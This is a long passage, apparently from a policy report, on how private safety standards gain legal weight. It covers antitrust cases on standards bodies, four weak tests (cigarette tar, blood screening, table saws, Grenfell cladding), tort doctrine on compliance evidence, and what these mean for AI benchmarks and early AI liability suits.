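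A majority of the Supreme Court held ASME, a nonprofit society, liable for a scheme it had not approved or profited from, because the two men had "apparent authority," meaning that outsiders reasonably took them to speak for the society. The majority reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it approved, it could avoid liability by not looking at what its committees did. This was the Court's first ruling on antitrust liability of this kind, according to *Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust Liability*, a law review comment on the decision.

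Hardin's role also weakens the case for trusting insurers. He helped a manufacturer against its rival even though he was an executive at an insurer with a stake in safe boilers, which might have made him seem an ideal chairman for a boiler safety committee. The procedures did not assign anyone else to check his answer.

### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

Hardin and James exploited a gap in ASME's procedures, but in the second case the companies outvoted their opponents. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt with little or no change. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls, and nearly all conduit on the market was steel. A company called Indian Head had begun making conduit from PVC, a plastic,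 and claimed it was cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. There was also a scientific concern that PVC might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

One of the NFPA's expert panels approved Indian Head's proposal to allow plastic conduit in the 1981 code. It then needed only a majority of the members present at the association's annual meeting in Boston. Steel conduit makers discussed the threat at trade association meetings in January and February 1980 and agreed to bring as many voters as they could. Allied Tube, the largest of them, promised to bring at least 100, according to the Second Circuit's *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*.

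The steel companies and their supporters recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote against plastic, and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. Few recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the meeting, and none spoke.

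The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them. Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board, which concluded that the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them.

Indian Head then sued Allied. The jury found that Allied had broken no NFPA rule and had acted at least partly because it believed plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found that Allied had subverted the consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it set damages at $3.8 million before tripling. The trial judge overturned the verdict. Antitrust law does not punish companies for lobbying a legislature, and the judge thought the NFPA was much like one because so many governments adopted its code.

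The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this comparison seven to two. Justice Brennan wrote that no government had given the NFPA official authority, and that some of its decision-makers stood to gain from excluding a competitor. Allied's recruits had helped make the decision, which went beyond trying to persuade an independent body. Following the association's rules was no defense if those rules failed to prevent such bias. Justice White, dissenting, saw little difference between lobbying governments and shaping a code written for governments to adopt.

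The NFPA allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three stories in its 1984 code, and in all buildings in 1987. The vote in Boston had therefore kept plastic conduit out of the code for one edition, and out of taller buildings for two.

### What antitrust law punishes

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Any product standard restrains trade to some extent, since companies that agree on one also agree not to make or buy products that fail it. Courts generally allow a standard if its benefits outweigh the harm to competition. The defendants in *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube* broke the law by using a standards body to exclude a competitor. The damages in both cases compensated a manufacturer for lost business, and neither appeals court had to decide which product was safer. The Second Circuit called that question "obviously irrelevant" in *Hydrolevel*.

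A weak standard that all of a standards body's members agree on may escape antitrust challenge, because private plaintiffs can bring antitrust suits only for an injury to their business or property. If every firm can pass a test, none loses sales because of it, and no competitor has a reason to complain. A customer physically injured by the product would ordinarily have to sue for negligence or a defective product instead.

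Firms that agree not to compete on safety may be illegally restraining trade, even if they exclude nobody. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. But such a case requires a government willing to bring it and evidence that the firms agreed to hold something back. A committee that set a weak standard after an honest discussion would be much harder to challenge.

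Joint lobbying is another gap in antitrust law. Brennan stressed that the steel companies could still campaign together for laws against plastic conduit with full antitrust immunity. AI companies that jointly ask a legislature to give legal protection to firms that pass their test would ordinarily have the same immunity, however weak the test.

### The laws that made government rely on private standards

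Governments had long been free to borrow private standards. In 1981 and 1996 Congress went further and told federal agencies to prefer them.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, regulates the safety of household products. Under the Consumer Product Safety Amendments of 1981, it must rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing its own rule if following the standard would "eliminate or adequately reduce" the risk of injury and firms are likely to comply in substantial numbers. The amendments also required the commission, when it started work on a rule, to invite the public to submit an existing standard or a plan to develop one. An industry could therefore try to prevent a federal rule by writing its own standard.

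Relying on the industry's standard can protect consumers sooner than a federal rulemaking would, but the word "adequately" is open to interpretation, as a long dispute over table saws later showed. The commission has to justify rejecting the industry's standard before it can impose a stricter one, and much of the evidence it needs may belong to the companies.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which President Clinton signed in March 1996, directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, including when they regulate or buy products. An agency can decline if using such a standard would be unlawful or impractical, but it must explain why to the White House budget office. Under that office's guidance, a consensus body should be open, balance its members' interests and offer a way to appeal. A few companies writing a test among themselves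 would not meet that description.

Neither law protected companies from lawsuits by injured people. The European Community had already begun to presume that products meeting certain private standards complied with its product laws, but Congress created no similar presumption for negligence claims. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, obeying the commission's mandatory rules does not relieve a company of liability under state law. A manufacturer could therefore avoid a federal rule by following its industry's standard and still be found liable by a jury.

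## Four weak tests and what ended them

People may keep using a test long after someone has shown it is weak. This happened with the machine that rated cigarettes, the screening of donated blood for AIDS, the safety standard for table saws, and the fire tests behind the cladding on Grenfell Tower in London. These cases were chosen because they failed, so they show how failure happens but not how often. Other private standards, such as the boiler code, did much better.

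### The cigarette machine

In 1936, researchers at the American Tobacco Company described a way of smoking cigarettes by machine, with a two-second puff of 35 milliliters once a minute. They picked these numbers "arbitrarily," according to Harold Pillsbury's *Review of the Federal Trade Commission Method for Determining Cigarette Tar* (1996), while another researcher who had studied real smokers used 40 milliliters. In 1964 Clyde Ogg, a government tobacco chemist, published a protocol with the same settings. He had timed smokers on trains with a stopwatch and found that everybody smoked differently, so he settled on a puff that seemed reasonable.

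The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, adopted a slightly modified version in 1967. Its machine drew the smoke through filter pads. Chemists weighed what the pads had caught, subtracted the water and nicotine, and called the rest tar.

The FTC knew that the result would not show how much tar any particular smoker would inhale. It wanted a consistent way to compare brands, and the evidence at the time gave that approach some support. Health officials believed that less tar meant less harm. Scientists advising the Surgeon General thought that people who switched to low-tar brands did not generally smoke more to compensate, according to the U.S. government's brief in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (Garre, Kneedler et al., 2008).

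Manufacturers then redesigned the cigarette. The most important change was a ring of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine still takes a 35-milliliter puff, but if half of that is air, a cigarette that would have scored 16 milligrams of tar scores about 8. A smoker who wants the usual dose of nicotine can take bigger or more frequent puffs, or cover some of the holes with lips or fingers, and still get the 16 milligrams of tar. Researchers call this compensation. Low-tar cigarettes grew from 2% of the American market in 1967 to about 41% by 1979.

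In August 1967, the month the FTC announced its testing program, Philip Morris's vice president for research reported that the machine's figures appeared "erroneous and misleading" because smokers compensated for diluted smoke by taking larger puffs. The company later built a machine that could copy one person's way of smoking. A 1975 study using it found that people who usually smoked regular Marlboros took in no less smoke from Marlboro Lights. Philip Morris did not mention this research when the FTC asked about such compensation in 1983. In 1998, it and three other companies told the FTC that compensation was only "hypothesized."

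Rivals did expose one cigarette that scored too low, Brown & Williamson's Barclay. Its filter had channels that stayed open in the machine but not between a smoker's lips. It scored 1 milligram of tar, and after competitors complained in 1981, the FTC estimated the true figure at 3 to 7. Competitors had less reason to complain about ordinary vent holes, since any company could use them. Lorillard objected in 1977 that the machine covered some of the holes in its cigarettes and so scored them too high. The FTC refused to change the method, partly because new results would not have been comparable with old ones.

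In 1987 the FTC closed its laboratory and began using figures from one that cigarette manufacturers had set up in 1966 partly to check the FTC's results. Kozlowski, Whetzel and colleagues (2008) found in *Ignoring puff counts* that most of the manufacturers had wanted the FTC to publish tar per puff as well as tar per cigarette. The FTC never did, although R.J. Reynolds knew of more than 15 ways to change how many puffs the machine took.

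The test's legal protection began in March 1966, when the FTC told manufacturers by letter that it would not object to a plain statement of tar and nicotine content if the test supported the figures and the company claimed no health benefit. This narrow safe harbor applied only to action by the FTC, and deceptive claims remained illegal.

The Illinois Supreme Court gave the companies much more. In 2003 a trial judge had found Philip Morris liable for consumer fraud and awarded $10.1 billion to an estimated 1.14 million buyers of its light cigarettes. The buyers had sued over paying for a product that did not match its label, not over harm to their health. In December 2005 the Supreme Court threw out the award, four to two, because the Illinois fraud statute exempts conduct that a regulator has "specifically authorized." It held that the FTC had authorized words such as "light" through settlements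 with other companies. California Healthline's *Philip Morris Wins Illinois Supreme Court Tobacco Case* quotes the majority as saying that such authorization would bar liability even if the words were deceptive.

The majority had some grounds for this. Justice Garman's opinion in *Price v. Philip Morris, Inc.* (2005) describes a 1992 investigation in which the FTC concluded that "light" and "low tar" were not misleading if its test supported them. The FTC disagreed with the court's reading. In the *Altria* case, which Maine smokers brought against Philip Morris and its parent company, the government told the U.S. Supreme Court that the FTC's actions generally set a floor, not a ceiling.

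In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal law did not block the smokers' fraud claim. It also rejected the argument that had won in Illinois. Tobacco Control Laws' *Cleary v. Philip Morris USA* reports that the Court said the settlement with American Brands had only forbidden conduct and, in any case, bound nobody else. But *Altria* concerned federal preemption, while *Price* was decided on an exemption in a state law. An attempt to revive the Illinois award failed in 2015.

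The FTC had withdrawn its 1966 guidance less than three weeks before the *Altria* decision. Of the 36 comments the agency received, 27 supported withdrawal, according to its Federal Register notice (2008). The four major manufacturers objected that withdrawal would confuse consumers, especially since the guidance had been in place for over 40 years. By then a panel of scientists had concluded that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health. Commissioner Harbour's *Concurring Statement* described the withdrawal as removing the agency's "apparent imprimatur" from cigarette advertisements.

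Philip Morris's silence in 1983 and the companies' comments in 1998 come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture. The FTC originally chose the test for respectable reasons, but the companies' conduct probably helps explain why it lasted.

### The blood test that the industry declined

In early 1983 nobody had identified the virus that causes AIDS, so blood banks could not test for it directly. They could instead use a surrogate test, which looks for something that most people with a disease, or at risk of it, have in common. Many people at risk of AIDS had also had hepatitis B. In a study by the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), a test for hepatitis B antibodies was positive in 88% of the gay men with AIDS and all the drug users with AIDS. The CDC estimated that it would also be positive in about 5% of healthy donors outside the high-risk groups.

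The decision whether to use it fell largely to the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), whose members collected about half the nation's blood. The AABB wrote standards, inspected its members and lobbied governments. New Jersey accepted AABB inspection reports in place of its own when renewing licenses. The director of one New Jersey blood bank called the AABB's standards "basically the Bible," as Justice Pollock recounts in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996).

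At an emergency meeting in Atlanta on January 4, 1983, the CDC's scientists recommended surrogate testing and asking donors directly whether they belonged to a high-risk group. The AABB's representatives opposed both. Donald Francis of the CDC testified that he pounded on the table and asked how many deaths it would take before they acted. Nine days later the AABB and two other organizations called the evidence inconclusive and advised against routine laboratory screening, but they recommended taking medical histories that covered early symptoms of AIDS.

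The AABB had some grounds for its position. Rejecting 5% of healthy donors could cause shortages, and the reported rate of AIDS from transfusions in 1983 was only about 1 in 100,000 recipients. In April 1984 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought it unwise to commit to the hepatitis test when a better one might become available. But people could carry AIDS for years without symptoms, so reported cases would understate the risk. The chairman of the AABB's committee on the subject had privately guessed in December 1982 that blood could spread the disease. In January 1983 he wrote that "the most we can do in this situation is buy time." Stanford University's blood bank began its own surrogate testing that summer.

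The FDA's caution is also weaker support than it seems, because a regulator that takes its view from an industry adds little independent evidence that the industry is right. The Institute of Medicine later found that the FDA had relied too much on analyses from industry members of its advisory council, and the AABB was active on that council.

The AABB also knew that its advice could help its members in court. In December 1983 its general counsel told members that courts often cited AABB standards as evidence of appropriate practice, and would probably give weight to its joint recommendations on AIDS. Most states had already protected blood banks from liability without fault, so an infected patient had to prove negligence, which made the standard of care crucial.

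California's courts made industry practice close to a complete defense. Justice Perley (1992) wrote that the trial in *Osborn v. Irwin Memorial Blood Bank*, over a baby infected at three weeks old, was reportedly the first to find a blood bank liable for transmitting AIDS. The appeals court found no substantial evidence of negligence in the bank's testing. As Perley restated the rule in a later case, a patient had to show that a blood bank had taken less care than other blood banks ordinarily did. Under that rule, if all blood banks declined to test, none was negligent for not testing.

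Colorado gave industry practice less weight. Susie Quintana received infected plasma during surgery and sued the blood bank. The trial judge applied the industry's standard in a way that effectively prevented her from arguing that the standard itself was deficient, and the jury found for the blood bank. In *United Blood Services v. Quintana* (1992), the Colorado Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that following the industry's standard creates a presumption of due care, which a patient can rebut with expert evidence that the whole industry did too little, according to LexPlug's *United Blood Services v. Quintana*. The court cited *The T.J. Hooper*.

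New Jersey's courts went further and held the AABB, which wrote the standard, liable. William Snyder contracted the virus from platelets he received during heart surgery in August 1984. The jury found the AABB negligent for not recommending surrogate testing and assigned it 30% of the blame, or $405,000 of $1.35 million. The state's supreme court upheld the verdict in 1996. The AABB had never handled the platelets, but it had encouraged blood banks, hospitals and patients to rely on its rules.

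The AABB warned that liability would discourage open scientific debate and lead to badly designed standards. Justice Garibaldi, dissenting, would have held the AABB liable only for acting in bad faith, because its work resembled a government's. The majority answered that no statute had created the AABB, that it made its decisions in closed sessions, and that its members had a large financial interest. The court contrasted it with bodies that had won immunity because they acted under authority granted by the government. An industry body might therefore gain protection from lawsuits if a legislature gave it an official role.

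Courts have disagreed on the liability of standards-writers. A California appeals court ruled for the AABB in the case of a child infected in December 1984, according to *Bad Blood* (2000), an article by the law firm Reed Smith. California had by then made AABB standards its legal minimum for blood banks.

The practice ended when blood banks began to use a direct test for the virus, which the government approved in March 1985, about two years after the meeting in Atlanta and seven years before *Quintana*. The lawsuits compensated some patients and may have made standards-writers more careful later, but they came too late to change how anyone screened blood in 1984.

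### Table saws

Underwriters Laboratories publishes the voluntary safety standard for table saws, and a panel that includes manufacturers votes on it. The standard relies on a guard over the spinning blade, but users often remove the guard because it gets in the way of some cuts. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that American emergency rooms treated about 30,800 people in 2015 for injuries from touching a table saw's blade, and that about 4,700 of them had lost a finger or another part of the hand.

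Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a physics doctorate, had built a different safeguard by 2000. His saw, the SawStop, puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. A finger conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so the signal changes at the first touch, and a spring pushes a block of aluminum into the teeth. The blade stops within about five thousandths of a second, and the user usually gets only a nick. The big manufacturers did not take the licenses Gass offered them, so he started his own company.

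The manufacturers had reasons besides cost to resist the brake. It destroys itself when it fires, wet wood can set it off, and Gass held patents that would have forced every competitor to pay him. When Bosch sold a saw with its own version, SawStop persuaded a federal trade agency to block imports of the saw. A standard that required the brake might have given SawStop a near monopoly, the misuse of standards that Stigler's theory would predict.

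Carlos Osorio, a flooring installer, badly injured his hand in 2005 while using a Ryobi saw without its guard. He sued the maker, One World Technologies, arguing that the saw should have had a flesh-detecting brake. The brake might have added about $150 to a saw that sold for under $200. A jury found Osorio 35% at fault but awarded him $1.5 million.

In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), One World argued on appeal that Osorio's theory would make nearly every table saw on the market defective. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, upheld the verdict because the jury had heard evidence that a safer design was feasible and could balance its benefits against the added cost and weight. The jury could find the saw defective even though most of the industry also left the device out.

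The standard stayed in place anyway. Manufacturers could treat an occasional verdict as a cost of business, and juries in some other cases found for them. The panel did not reach consensus on a proposal to add a flesh-detecting brake to the standard. SawStop also filed an antitrust suit accusing its competitors of agreeing not to license the brake and of manipulating the standard. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the licensing claim go ahead but not the claim about the standard, because the standard had not stopped SawStop from selling its saws. The licensing claim later failed because SawStop had sued too late.

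No federal rule has replaced the voluntary standard either. Gass petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission for one in 2003. The commission had to show that the voluntary standard was inadequate, and its staff found no clear fall in injuries after the standard introduced better guards. In 2017 it proposed a limit on how deeply a saw may cut a test probe that stands in for a finger. It estimated the net benefit at $625 million to $2.3 billion a year, so by its estimate the brake easily passed the Hand formula. SawStop promised in 2024 to give up a key patent if the rule took effect, but the commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

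### Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire in a 24-story block of flats in west London spread to the outside wall and killed 72 people. A recent renovation had covered the building in panels made of two thin aluminum sheets with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In September 2024, the final report of the public inquiry, led by the retired judge Martin Moore-Bick, explained how such panels had come to have respectable safety documents.

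Government guidance recommended that the outer surface of a tall building meet a grade called Class 0. Products earned this grade in small laboratory tests, which mainly measured how readily flames spread across the surface. A panel with plastic behind an aluminum face could do well because the test flame met the aluminum, but a real fire could reach the plastic at the edges and joints. In 2001 the government paid for a large-scale test in which panels of this kind burned violently. It kept the results confidential and left Class 0 in the guidance.

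Unlike the AABB's members, the manufacturers here did not write the test. Their influence came from choosing what to send to the laboratory and what to tell people about the results. The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation:

- Arconic made the panels. Its own tests from 2004 showed that they performed far worse when folded into hanging trays, the form later used at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately hid this from the market. Arconic denies misleading anyone.
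- Celotex made most of the insulation. Its first full-scale wall test failed in early 2014. It passed a second test that May after adding fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors, and it left the boards out of its marketing.
- Kingspan made a small part of the insulation. For years it used a 2005 test of one particular wall to sell its product for tall buildings in general, even after it had changed the product and later tests had gone badly.

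Several organizations should have caught this. The Building Research Establishment, a privatized government laboratory, ran the full-scale tests. The inquiry criticized its lack of rigor and found that some of its staff had been complicit in the Celotex test. The British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, stated in 2008 that Arconic's panel could be regarded as Class 0, but it did not have the worst test results. Manufacturers paid for its certificates, and the inquiry thought it was too willing to accommodate them. Local building inspectors relied on certificates they had no practical way to check.

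Under the Building Act 1984, proof that a builder followed the official guidance may count as "tending to negative liability" for breaking the building regulations. This is evidence in the builder's favour, but it does not give the builder immunity. In practice a certificate carried more weight, because architects, contractors and inspectors took it as a reason to stop asking questions.

The fire led the government to ban such panels and other combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 meters in England. The ban came in December 2018, 17 years after the government's own test. The government removed Class 0 from the guidance in March 2025. The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator should test and certify products. The government agreed to create the regulator but not to give it that job, because the regulator would then have to police its own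 certificates.

### The four cases compared

No court ruling ended any of these tests, and tests with stronger legal protection did not always last longer. The table saw standard had some of the weakest protection and is the only one still in place. Who can replace a test, and whether they have the evidence, matters at least as much as legal protection. The FTC could have acted on Philip Morris's research decades earlier if it had seen it. The British government had the results of its own fire test and did nothing.

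| | Cigarettes | Blood | Table saws | Grenfell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the test or practice | Tobacco company researchers, then government chemists | The blood banks' association | A private panel that includes manufacturers | Government and standards bodies; manufacturers chose the samples |
| What it missed | Smokers inhaling more to get their nicotine | Infected donors without symptoms | Hands touching an unguarded blade | Burning plastic behind a metal surface |
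| Legal protection | No FTC action; a complete defense in Illinois | From a presumption of care to near-immunity, depending on the state | Evidence of care | Evidence of compliance |
| Time it outlasted the evidence | 41 years | About 2 years | Over 20 years so far | About 17 years |
| What ended it | The FTC withdrew its guidance | A direct test for the virus | Nothing yet | A fire that killed 72 people |

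## Written standards in court since the 1960s

A company that followed a written safety standard can usually tell the jury so, but the jury can usually still find against it. American courts have broadly taken this approach since 1965, when the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the first volumes of its second Restatement of Torts. The Restatement summarizes the law that state judges have made case by case on torts, which are civil wrongs, such as negligence, for which an injured person can sue. Courts do not have to follow it, but they often do.

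The 1965 volumes also helped spread products liability, under which the seller of a defective product may have to pay for the harm it causes even if the seller was careful. An injured person can therefore often sue on two grounds, and a written standard may matter more to one than the other.

### The Restatement rules

The third Restatement covers defective products in a 1998 volume and most negligence cases in one from 2010. These are its main rules on custom, statutes and regulations:

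| What the defendant did | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Followed custom | Evidence of care, but the jury may still find negligence |
| Departed from custom in a way that increased the risk | Evidence of negligence, but the jury may still find that the defendant took care |
| Obeyed a safety statute or regulation | Evidence of care, but the jury may still find that the defendant should have done more |
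| Broke a safety statute or regulation without an excuse | Negligence, if the rule's purpose was to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim |
| Sold a product that met a safety statute or regulation | The jury considers this, but may still find the product defective |
| Sold a product that did not meet one | The product is defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses |

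Courts generally treat a voluntary standard, which would probably include an industry's AI benchmark, like custom, unless a government has written it into law.

A defendant can lose a case for breaking a safety regulation, but obeying the regulation is not enough by itself to win. Private standards work in a similar way, though less strictly. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A firm that helps write a standard therefore has a reason to keep it modest. An injured person's lawyer can use a demanding standard against the firm if it falls short, while meeting an easy one still provides some evidence of care.

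### Deference to doctors

The main exception is medicine. A doctor who followed accepted practice has usually met the standard of care, and a patient normally needs an expert witness to show otherwise. If doctors disagree about treatment, following a respectable minority is usually enough. The rule that protected California's blood banks was a version of this one. Judges defer to the profession partly because jurors cannot easily assess medical decisions. Licensing boards can also discipline bad doctors, which gives patients some protection apart from lawsuits.

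The Supreme Court of Washington made a rare departure from this rule in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors for years about her contact lenses. They first tested her for glaucoma, which can cause blindness, when she was 32 and had already lost most of her peripheral vision. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court quoted *The T.J. Hooper* and held the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was cheap, simple and harmless.

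A cheap test may be expensive to give to every patient. At a hypothetical $5 per test, testing 25,000 patients to find one case would cost $125,000, before any follow-up of false alarms. Saving someone's sight might justify that expense, but the profession's practice was not obviously careless. Washington's legislature tried to restore the customary standard in 1975, and courts elsewhere have rarely followed *Helling*.

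Courts might defer to AI developers' customary practices, as they do to doctors'. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the legal scholar Choi (2024) argues that this approach may suit developers because AI practices change quickly and vary by use, so judges would struggle to define one reasonable way to build a system. Experts would have to testify about what developers do, and courts could still penalize obviously unacceptable practices. But Choi observes that commercial developers are relatively few and use similar methods. The defendants would therefore set most of the custom that excused them. Unlike doctors, AI engineers also have no licensing board to discipline them.

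### When federal approval displaces state claims

Most injury claims arise under state law, which Congress can override. Two Supreme Court decisions a year apart show when a federal agency's approval overrides state law.

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during a heart procedure. The FDA had approved the device after its most demanding review. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the state-law duties Riegel sought to enforce were such requirements, so the claims failed.

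Whether FDA review protected a manufacturer from lawsuits depended on the kind of review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared because it was similar to devices already on sale. That kind of review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 hours for the FDA's more demanding review.

Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost a hand and forearm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug and its warning label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court still upheld Levine's award, six to three. Congress had not passed a clause like the one applied in *Riegel* for prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

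A federal rule can also displace a state claim that conflicts with it, even without an explicit clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court rejected, five to four, a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. A decision not to regulate usually has less effect. The Coast Guard decided against requiring propeller guards on boats, but in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) the Court let a lawsuit over an unguarded propeller go ahead.

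All these cases depended on what Congress or a federal agency had done. A private AI benchmark cannot displace state law unless Congress or an agency gives it that power.

### A survey of 107 cases

In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) examined how courts use written standards. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for decisions that used phrases such as "industry standard" or the initials of standards bodies alongside words about liability or product design. They checked the results by hand and kept 107 cases with relevant discussion of standards.

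They concluded that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive" and that noncompliance alone is rarely enough. Much depends on what a party wants the standard to prove. In a 2002 Mississippi case, a standard published in 1975 could not by itself show what an industry knew in 1974. In a 2008 case, a federal appeals court let an expert rely on a standard published after the manufacturer made its machine, because the expert used it only to show that a safer design was feasible.

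Some courts also consider who wrote a standard. A federal judge in Georgia trusted standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) partly because of how ISO develops them. In a 2003 Wisconsin case, the court noted doubts about whether a standards committee represented a broad range of interests. An injured person could raise the same doubts about a benchmark that AI companies wrote among themselves.

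Hurwitz and Lu warn that their sample is not comprehensive, is too small for econometric analysis, and mixes states with different rules. They therefore recommend reading it as a guide to recurring questions, not as proof of how courts behave. The article's abstract is less cautious.

They also disclose that, after summarizing the cases and outlining the argument, they used ChatGPT 5.2 Pro to look for further patterns and write a first draft of the survey and the predictions about AI, which they then revised. They asked it to check for invented cases and quotations, but at least one error seems to remain. A footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.," which appears to merge a Pennsylvania case and a New York case that the article cites separately elsewhere.

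A bigger weakness is that the article does not count how many complying companies won. Reported decisions also leave out most settlements, as well as injured people who never found a lawyer because the product met the standard. The survey is therefore better evidence of how judges reason about standards than of how often standards protect companies. Its main conclusion is still credible because it agrees with the Restatement and the clearest exceptions come from statutes.

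### Pennsylvania's exclusion of compliance evidence

In strict products liability cases, Pennsylvania gives compliance even less weight than the Restatement does. Michael Sullivan, a carpenter, fell through the platform of a rolling scaffold and sued its maker, Werner. The trial judge did not let Werner tell the jury that the scaffold met industry and government standards, and the jury awarded $2.5 million. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the judge's decision to exclude that evidence. Such a claim is about whether the product is defective, and the court reasoned that evidence of compliance "diverts attention from the product's attributes" to the maker's conduct and the opinion of a standards body.

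The rule applies to strict liability claims over a product's design. A company accused of negligence can still point to the standards it followed, because a negligence claim concerns the company's conduct. California takes a middle position and lets a manufacturer use industry custom to show whether a safer design was feasible or what it would have cost, but not to show that the manufacturer was careful. Illinois lets the jury consider compliance but does not treat it as decisive.

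If Pennsylvania's courts decide that a chatbot is a product, its developer may in some cases be barred from mentioning a passing benchmark score. The same score could be useful evidence in Illinois. A developer that sells in every state cannot count on any one of these rules.

### Predictions about AI standards

Hurwitz and Lu predict that courts are unlikely to treat AI standards as safe harbors, at least in the near term. Older standards usually drew on decades of accidents and engineering experience, which gave judges some reason to trust them. Standards bodies are writing AI standards before comparable experience with AI exists. Hurwitz and Lu expect lawyers to use the AI standards mainly to support expert testimony, for example about which precautions were feasible.

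*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force." Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. A NIST supplement on generative AI suggests that companies plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. The paper concludes that many AI companies are already breaching a duty of care, unless they have unpublished plans of this kind.

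These two views conflict less than they seem to, because Hurwitz and Lu are mostly concerned with whether a standard can protect a company that follows it, while Kierans and colleagues are concerned with companies that don't follow it. A court could use the framework against a company that falls short of it without accepting compliance as a complete defense.

But Kierans and colleagues overstate their case. NIST tells companies to apply the framework as suits their needs, and a suggestion is hardly an industry custom if most companies ignore it. And the lack of a plan would matter in a negligence case only if it helped cause the injury. At most, the framework is evidence that a precaution was known and feasible.

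Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is especially important for AI because it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Products liability may not apply, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Negligence also covers harm from models that a company uses only internally or that are stolen from it, where there may be no sale to trigger products liability.

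Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability but thinks it makes some claims too hard to prove. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family may need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong. Many suitable experts used to work for AI companies, may still own shares in them, or need their cooperation to do research. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction alone. The developer could still present its benchmark scores, but the family could get to a jury without first finding fault with the benchmark. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took care, whereas a safe harbor would presume that it did.

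Better rules of proof would not remove every drawback of liability. Ramakrishnan and supporters of safe harbors both worry that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Ramakrishnan instead proposes giving government bodies or neutral experts the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing those risks.

### The first AI cases

On April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. At the trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the judge let Tesla rely on SAE J3016, an engineering society's scale of driving automation, to argue that its system was only at level 2, at which a human driver must supervise it constantly.

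In August 2025 the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay $243 million, about $200 million of it in punitive damages. SAE J3016 did not protect Tesla from liability, although it may be part of the reason the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The case is weak evidence about safety tests, because SAE J3016 defines levels of automation and does not test whether a car is safe.

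In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in August. A business coalition wants the appeals court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026), a modern version of the old custom defense. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages.

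The best-known early chatbot case ended before any court could decide how much weight to give a safety standard. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her main claims go ahead. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and four related ones.

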